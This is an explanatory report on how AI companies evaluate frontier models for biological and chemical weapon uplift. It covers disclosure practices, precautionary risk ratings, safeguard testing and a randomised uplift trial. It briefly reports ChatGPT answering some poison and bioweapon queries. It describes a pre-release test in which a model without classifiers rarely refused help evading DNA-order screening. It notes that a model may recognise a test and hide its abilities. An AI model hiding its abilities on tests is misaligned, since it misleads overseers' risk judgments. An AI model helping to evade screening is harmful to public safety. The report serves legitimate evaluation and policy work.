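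Private review by an outside expert is most useful for elicitation, because the expert can see the prompts and tools and confirm that the testers followed good practice. It is less useful for explaining a risk rating, because a company can usually describe its reasoning publicly without revealing dangerous detail and so has little excuse for sharing it only with a reviewer. The value of the review also depends on the reviewer's independence and access. If an outside body runs its own tests on a model, that does not mean it has endorsed the company's tests, which it may never have seen.

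### What companies disclosed in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the leading companies were publishing more about their tests. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, compared nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June. The Institute did not use STREAM, but its grading sheets cover several of the same points.

Anthropic reported that its elicitation of Claude Opus 4.7 included extended reasoning, specialised biology tools and versions trained not to refuse. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 four attempts at each task in a test of protein binding, and Meta sampled up to ten answers per task in one of its tests of Muse Spark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, gives the limits for an RNA sequence design task. The model had a million tokens (the units of text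 that models process), a graphics processor and two hours of tool use, while human participants had two to three hours. Disclosing the token limit lets readers object that it may be too low to show the model's best work.

Even small details of this kind can be wrong. A week after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed the stated allowance for one evaluation from a million tokens to an unlimited budget. A reader who relied on the original figure would have underestimated how hard Anthropic had pushed the model. The correction appears in a dated log at the front of the card, and OpenAI (2026) keeps a similar log in its report on GPT-6 Astra.

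Comparisons with humans had also become more precise. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on three questions about each of 52 laboratory protocols, and reported that an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4 percent. Only 12 experts with PhDs took the test, so this figure depends on the few best of them. Because OpenAI disclosed how many experts took part, readers can see how uncertain the comparison is.

OpenAI made some progress on specifying which results would change its conclusions. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company set numerical thresholds in advance for the tests most relevant to its critical level, and GPT-5.5 fell below them. But the Institute found that numerical thresholds were still rare in companies' safety policies, so it was largely unclear what evidence would lead to stronger safeguards.

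Other companies disclosed much less. xAI's report on Grok 4.1 gave human baselines but no risk level. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to an earlier document on Gemini 3 Pro for test details, so it would lose credit under STREAM's single-document rule. The Institute found no description of ChemBio tests in the reports on the models it examined from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral.

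Companies did worst on independent checking. The Institute's reviewers found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Several companies let outsiders test their models before release, but some of them paid the testers or disclosed little about whether the testers were free to publish. Anthropic gave outside groups a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess for other dangers, such as acting autonomously, but disclosed no outside assessment of its chemical and biological conclusions. Those conclusions depended heavily on the judgement of a few experts, which is the kind of evidence readers find hardest to check.

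Some disclosure is becoming a legal duty. According to the Institute, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, some of which had yet to take effect, require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results by the time they release a new frontier model. Developers must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the Illinois law requires independent audits. The reporting provisions the Institute quotes from these laws require only summaries, and don't mention human baselines, elicitation or the results that would have changed a company's conclusion. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice, by contrast, agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods and to match the abilities of people who might misuse the model.

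## What companies did when tests stopped ruling danger out

After testing a model, a company can claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability, that it has the capability, or only that nobody can rule the capability out. In 2024, OpenAI claimed that o1-preview could not enable novices to create biological threats. By the summer of 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was making that claim about its best model. Both said they could not be sure whether their models were dangerous, and they applied the safeguards that their policies require for a dangerous model.

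Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability requires a clear failure on an easy test, and showing that it has one requires evidence that real beginners do better with the model than without it. "We can't rule it out" is much easier to defend, and is roughly what Righetti thought the published evidence on o1-preview supported.

### High ratings as a precaution

Anthropic acted first, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the protections that its policy reserves for models able to give people with basic technical training significant help with CBRN weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 was such a model, but the model's knowledge was extensive enough that the company could not clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. It also argued that applying the protections early would let it improve them in use while it kept studying the model.

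A month later, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected some successors of o3 to reach the high level, Fortune (2025) reported. In July, the company released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks for users with some autonomy. OpenAI now defined high capability as real help to novices in causing severe biological harm. It said it had no "definitive evidence" that this model gave such help, but rated it high as a precaution. In August, OpenAI gave the same reason, almost word for word, for treating the reasoning version of GPT-5 as high. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised the decision on ChatGPT agent as the kind of precaution that other developers should copy.

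OpenAI had no definitive evidence about novices in 2024 either, and it rated o1-preview medium. By the time it rated a model high without such evidence, its models had improved a great deal, but it had also changed its default rating for inconclusive evidence. A high rating probably had fewer drawbacks by then too. A company with safeguards ready can rate a model high and release it on the same day, so it has less reason to keep looking for tests that the model fails.

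In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was "continuing to treat" GPT-5.1 as high risk in biology and chemistry. In May 2026, it extended the rating to GPT-5.5 Instant, the first of its quicker conversational models to receive it. That August, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models for free and paying users with GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, and it treated both as high risk too. No OpenAI model had reached the critical level in any category until September, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached it in cybersecurity.

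Anthropic has one threshold for help with existing chemical or biological weapons and a separate, higher one for help with novel ones. In its September 2026 system card, the company treats Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Companies are therefore still ruling out danger, now from novel weapons, and Righetti's questions about what a test can prove apply to those judgments too.

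### The burden of proof moves to safeguards

If a company can show that a model is incapable of harm, it hardly matters whether the safeguards work. Once the company gives up that argument, safety depends on whether the safeguards stop someone determined to get around them. The company then needs evidence of how well refusals and classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) work, and of how quickly it notices and bans dangerous users.

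This evidence is also better at showing danger than safety. If testers find one method that reliably gets past the safeguards, the safeguards have failed. Finding none is reassuring only if the testers were at least as skilled and persistent as a real attacker.

There is some evidence that safeguards have let dangerous answers through. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, summarised a Wall Street Journal investigation into ChatGPT's use in the summer of 2025. Hundreds of users had asked how to make poisons and bioweapons, though OpenAI said most asked about poisons. Biology and terrorism experts reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but, according to the Journal, did not notify the authorities. The company said it refers credible threats to law enforcement. An accurate answer isn't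 uplift if the user could have found it in a book. Pearl also does not identify the models, so some answers may predate the July safeguards. Even so, a policy of refusing such questions did not always make ChatGPT refuse them.

A later case went better. SecureBio, the non-profit behind the virology test, examined a model before its launch and published the results in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, presumably the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. OpenAI then provided a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused all along, so ordinary users were not exposed. But anyone who got past the classifiers would have reached a model that rarely refused. Testers could find this weakness only by switching the classifiers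 off.

Companies have no agreed way to report the results of safeguard tests. STREAM covers tests of a model's capabilities but not of its safeguards. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations to fill this gap. It says companies should report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate figures for each category of biological risk and for harmless requests wrongly blocked. They should also report, in a standard form, how easily people can bypass the safeguards and what the model does once someone has. They should do this for every major way they offer the model, because its protection may be weaker on one platform than on another.

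GovAI also wants companies to specify how they will strengthen safeguards as models improve within a single risk level, and how they will reassess those safeguards after new findings. This matters because OpenAI's high level, for example, covers both ChatGPT agent and the much later GPT-5.6 Sol. GovAI's last two recommendations, which concern legitimate science, are that companies give vetted researchers fuller access and add oversight wherever they relax restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, already lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards.

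GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations mostly examine the model itself and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. If the Journal's account is right, OpenAI caught the users through monitoring, after they had received their answers.

### What would rule uplift in

A precautionary rating doesn't show whether the model actually helps anyone. In his August 2024 post, Righetti described a trial that could test this. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. They would have to find and adapt a protocol, buy equipment, get past suppliers' checks on customers and learn the manual skills. To keep participants safe, he suggested using a defective virus that would cause mild, treatable symptoms at worst and having an expert ready to intervene. A trusted team working with law enforcement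 could take over the most dangerous steps.

Righetti left open whether a 5 percent success rate should cause alarm or whether it would take 50 percent. The success rate among people using AI is not enough to decide whether to restrict the model, because restrictions do little if people succeed nearly as often without it. Whoever runs the trial therefore has to decide beforehand how large a gap between the groups with and without AI would justify restrictions.

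The trial by Hong and colleagues has come closest so far. The research organisation Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Righetti is one of the paper's two senior authors, listed under METR, although GovAI includes the paper among his publications. He helped conceive and design the trial and draft the paper, but did not collect or analyse the data.

| | Righetti's ideal trial | The trial by Hong and colleagues |
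|---|---|---|
| Time | About three months | Eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours |
| Laboratory | A secure room set up like a garage lab | A fully equipped professional laboratory |
| Materials | $50,000 each to buy their own | A stocked inventory that included irrelevant items |
| Task | One virus from start to finish | Five separate tasks, some of them simplified |
| Virus | Relatively harmless | A non-pathogenic virus |
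| Incentive | A large prize for success | Hourly pay and a bonus for completing the protocol |

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science, so they fit OpenAI's idea of a novice fairly well. All had four hours of training in using language models before the team randomly assigned them to groups. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from, and the team had registered its main outcome in advance.

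That outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

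The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. In cell culture, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7 against 62.5 percent) and significant, but excluding dropouts makes the comparison less secure. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored. After seeing how few people had finished, the team pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

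Records of how participants used the models suggest why the benefit was small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often gave wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. An expert might have noticed these errors, but a novice often can't. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what sterile technique looks like. The AI group's confidence in the models fell between weeks two and eight, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

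Hong and colleagues had chosen these models partly for their high scores on ProtocolQA and on cloning questions, which cover two of the skills that OpenAI tested in 2024. Despite those scores, the models did not help beginners much, as one would expect from Righetti's rule.

### What the null result leaves possible

The trial is itself a proxy test, so Righetti's two conditions apply to it. It was clearly easier than making a weapon, since participants had a good laboratory and a full stockroom and never had to join the steps together. It is less clear that AI failed to help. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. A standard calculation from the counts puts the true success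 rate with AI between 10 percentage points lower and 7 points higher than the rate without it. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is entirely possible.

OpenAI may well have been right about novices in 2024. o1-preview was older and weaker than the models in the trial, so if those gave beginners modest help at best, o1-preview probably gave them less. But OpenAI's published evidence didn't establish this, because o1-preview could have had the same scores and still been a useful coach. The trial that makes this unlikely appeared 17 months later, and because it was about viruses, it provides little evidence about chemical weapons.

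It is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. GPT-5 arrived only when the trial was more than half over, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They point out that newer biology-specific systems make far fewer errors in sequence analysis, where the models in the trial gave participants poor help.

Better-trained users might also get more out of the same models. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and a model can hardly assess the health of cells without one. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did no better at cell culture, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed much. The lack of evidence about people with some laboratory experience is a bigger gap. SecureBio expects the first attackers to be people who could almost succeed without AI, and the trial excluded such people.

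### From a trial result to a risk estimate

If a later trial did find a gap of 10 percentage points, a company would still have to decide whether that justified restricting its model. Righetti offered a way to make that decision in his 2025 report for GovAI. He considered one kind of attack, in which up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, engineer a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

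He identified three barriers to such an attack: knowing which virus would spread, doing the laboratory work, and obtaining materials without being stopped. AI could lower each barrier, and he defined a capability threshold for each. His main scenario, which brings his count of capable people to about 980,000, combines a "lab coach" with an "ops coach". A randomised trial would have to show that the lab coach adds 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates who succeed. The ops coach would have to help people write attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory.

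His model has six inputs. Three determine how many people are capable of an attack. The others are the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. He estimated that 3 in 100 million science graduates would try each year, and twice as many if AI made it easier. He put the chance of an epidemic at about 20 percent and the deaths at 2.5 million.

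In his main scenario, the yearly probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. He valued the difference at about $100 billion, the figure OpenAI uses to define severe harm in its framework. If AI also helped people identify dangerous viruses, expected deaths would reach 50,000 a year. For all these figures, he assumed that companies add no further safeguards, and he left out larger groups and states.

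OpenAI's report on o1-preview lacked this kind of explicit reasoning from a test result to a risk level. The gap in the null trial was at most about 7 points, below Righetti's laboratory threshold of 10, so the trial gives no sign that mid-2025 models had crossed it. However, the participants had not yet graduated and worked on an easier task than influenza.

The estimates are very uncertain. In the main scenario, the 90 percent range for the yearly probability is 0.15 to 13 percent, which overlaps with the range of 0.02 to 1.4 percent for a world without such AI. Nobody has good data on how many people would attempt such an attack. The outside experts and forecasters gave somewhat lower figures, with the probability rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. But they gave these figures while reviewing Righetti's analysis, so their rough agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be.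 The model is mainly useful for showing people which input they disagree about.

### What cheap tests are still good for

Companies release models every few months, and nobody can run a large laboratory trial for each one. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends benchmarks for this reason. A well-powered trial costs millions of dollars, and researchers might repeat it once a year. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands to develop and far less to run on each new model. SecureBio compares benchmarks to experiments on cells in drug research, which are less convincing than clinical trials but much better than theory alone.

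It also argues that benchmarks can still rule danger out. If testers draw out a model's best performance and it still clearly lacks the relevant knowledge, it probably poses no corresponding risk. SecureBio builds such tests, so it has an interest in the argument. But it acknowledges that scores usually understate what a model can do, that a model may recognise a test and hide its abilities, and that a company may have reasons to prefer a low score. A mistaken all-clear would also do far more harm than a false alarm.

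The leading models now beat experts on many of these benchmarks, so companies have few failures left to point to. Benchmarks can still reassure people about smaller and cheaper models, and harder benchmarks may reassure them that a model falls below the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons.

SecureBio's more ambitious idea is to calibrate benchmarks against trials. Researchers would use a trial's records to find where a model's advice failed people, then write test questions about those points. If newer models answered correctly, that would suggest they might have helped the participants more. SecureBio calls such measures "correlates of uplift", after the immune markers that researchers use to predict whether a vaccine works. A few trials could then support many cheap tests, provided that the scores track what happens in the laboratory, which nobody has yet shown.

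One reader of SecureBio's post pointed out that a trial showing uplift would not need repeating, because later models would presumably help at least as much, and the open question would be whether the safeguards hold. A null result applies only to the models tested, and the models in Hong and colleagues' trial were at least six months old when they published their null result.
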